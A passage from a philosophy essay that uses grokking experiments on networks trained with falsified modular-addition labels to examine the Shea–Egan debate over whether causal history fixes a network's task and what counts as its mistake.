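Researchers have also trained networks on lists that contain false sums, so giving the sum and giving the listed answer come apart. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, replaced the correct answers for some training pairs with random ones. Depending on the conditions, their networks ended up in different states, including these:

| Conditions | Answers to falsified training pairs | Answers to unseen pairs |
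|---|---|---|
| No measures against overfitting | the false answer | the sum |
| Enough weight decay | the sum | the sum |
| Very many false answers or very little data | the false answer | guesses |

In one experiment, Doshi and colleagues trained networks on half of all pairs and falsified 35% of the training answers. With enough weight decay, a network can match only about 65% of its training answers while getting every unseen pair right. They describe such networks as correcting the false examples, but under the loss, each correction is an error. If the loss and the training list alone determined the task, giving the true sum for a falsified pair would be a mistake.

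Shea's account does better here because it is based on which past outcomes explain what the network does now. The network gives the sum for nearly every pair, and it does so because sums matched most of the answers on the list. So giving the sum is both robust and stabilized, while giving the listed answer is not robust.

The networks trained without measures against overfitting are harder to judge. They learned both the rule and the exceptions, largely in different units. When Doshi and colleagues removed the units whose weights were least periodic, the networks lost the false answers but still got unseen sums right. Removing the most periodic units first had the opposite effect. Training had reinforced both groups, so when such a network gives a falsified pair its false answer, the memorizing units are doing what training reinforced them to do. The answer is a mistake only if we have already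 decided that the task is to add.

In an even more lopsided case, Liu and Lu (2026, *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 113 on about 6,400 pairs. When they falsified 80% of the answers, leaving about 1,300 true examples, the networks' outputs fitted the false answers. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, the reduced networks added unseen pairs almost perfectly.

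They conclude that a network like this has learned the correct rule but that memorized noise masks it. The experiment supports the causal part of this claim, since the periodic part of the weights can do the sums without the rest. But to say "masks" is also to assume that the network should be adding. Four fifths of the feedback rewarded something other than addition, so one could equally say that a tendency to add gets in the way of reproducing the list.

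Shea might answer that only systematic stabilization counts, and that random false answers aren't systematic. He does exclude outcomes that feedback rewarded by accident. But the false answers were random only when Liu and Lu chose them. After that, training used the same ones in each of 200,000 passes through the data, so feedback rewarded them regularly.

### Do the causes pick out one task?

Egan (2020) argues in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's theory depends on the theorist's preferences even when it is applied to animals. In the frog example, Shea chooses among the candidate contents by picking the correlation that explains the frog's success without relying on another. The fact that small dark things trigger the frog's tongue explains how it gets fed only if we add that such things are usually nutritious, whereas the fact that nutritious things trigger it explains this without the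 addition.

Egan accepts that all these correlations are objective, but she objects that the frog exploits each of them equally, so the favoured one isn't objectively more direct. It gives a more transparent explanation only once we have described the frog's task as getting nutrients. A theorist may well prefer it for that reason, but the reason is pragmatic, so a naturalistic theory of content can't use it.

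Shea replies that causes, not the theorist, determine which candidate is the content. A frog survives because it swallowed a fly, and the fly's black colour did nothing to keep the frog alive. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only its mass tips the scales. He concedes that causes may not determine whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". His reply is a fair defence against the candidate "small dark moving thing", but it leaves some of the indeterminacy that Egan started from.

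The same test gives an awkward result for the memorizing network, which neither Egan nor Shea discusses. The training program compares each output with the answer on the list, and the loss falls when they match. Outputting the sum lowers the loss only because the list happens to contain sums. So the most direct cause of reinforcement is a match with the list, and the list sets no standard for 68 and 57. We can get addition as the standard by going further back, to the program that added the numbers when it wrote the list, but then the standard comes from whoever chose that program.

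Shea has a stronger case once a network generalizes. Suppose a network has learned the rotation algorithm but answers 5 to 68 and 57 because of weights left over from the memorizing stage. Quus fits all of its answers, while addition fits all but this one. A realist can still point to a causal difference between the rotation circuit, which training reinforced for giving sums, and the leftover weights, which were never reinforced for answering 5 to this pair. Interventions could show that the leftover weights produced the 5, which would be a good reason to call the answer a mistake by a network that adds rather than a success by a network that "quadds".

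Egan can accept all these facts and still ask what the word "mistake" adds to them. In her reply to Shea's book, she says that attributing correctness and mistakes lets philosophers evaluate unconscious processes as they would evaluate a person's reasoning. This may be worthwhile, but cognitive scientists can state everything they need in causal terms. Shea answers that correlations alone don't determine which outcomes count as successes, but a history of stabilization does. His book treats representation as a descriptive category, though, and doesn't claim that this history makes it genuinely normative. "Success" then means roughly an outcome of the kind that history has stabilized, so he and Egan disagree less than their dispute suggests.

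### Causes and reasons

If neither of them derives a real "ought" from causes, perhaps nobody can. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought it a radical mistake to suppose that facts about knowledge could be analysed completely into other kinds of fact. He compared it to the naturalistic fallacy in ethics, the attempt to define what is good in terms of what is the case. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, uses this idea against Egan. Philosophers in Sellars's tradition distinguish the space of causes, where physical laws apply, from the space of reasons, where we justify and criticize what people think and do.

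Chirimuuta agrees with Egan that scientific explanations should stay within the space of causes. But if scientists exclude intentional relations from the start, not finding any doesn't show that they don't exist or are less real than causal ones. Egan has written that notions like representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic account of our capacities. Chirimuuta objects that this gives no reason to be deflationary about those notions in the space of reasons, where they belong.

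In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says we don't have to choose between science and our ordinary picture of ourselves. She rejects only a philosophical mixture of the two, which treats everyday talk of beliefs as an early version of cognitive science. She also doubts that we can always separate causes from reasons in practice. When we say what someone believes, we are usually both explaining what they did and judging whether it was rational.

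This reply protects ordinary talk about people, but Chirimuuta's objection also affects the division between theory and gloss. If Sellars is right, "mistake" can't be shorthand for causal facts, as Egan takes "represents an edge" to be, because no list of such facts would mean the same thing. The gloss would then add a standard that the causal facts lack. Egan can accept this, since she holds that the everyday description of the capacity a theory sets out to explain already contains normative elements. But the gloss would still be more than a convenient summary of the theory.

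The objection also challenges her claim that function-theoretic descriptions are normative. If a theory proper may contain only causes, it seems that it can't contain a standard of correct addition. One way to ease the problem is to distinguish providing a standard for comparison from requiring the network to meet it, since "normative" can mean either. The sum of 68 and 57 modulo 113 is 12, not 5. A theory can include a comparison of the network's answers with such sums, or with quus, without implying that the network ought to compute either function. The demand that it give sums comes from people who want an adder. On this view, the theory proper can include a measure of how far an answer departs from any function we choose, but calling the departure a mistake belongs to the gloss, even when the task is arithmetic.
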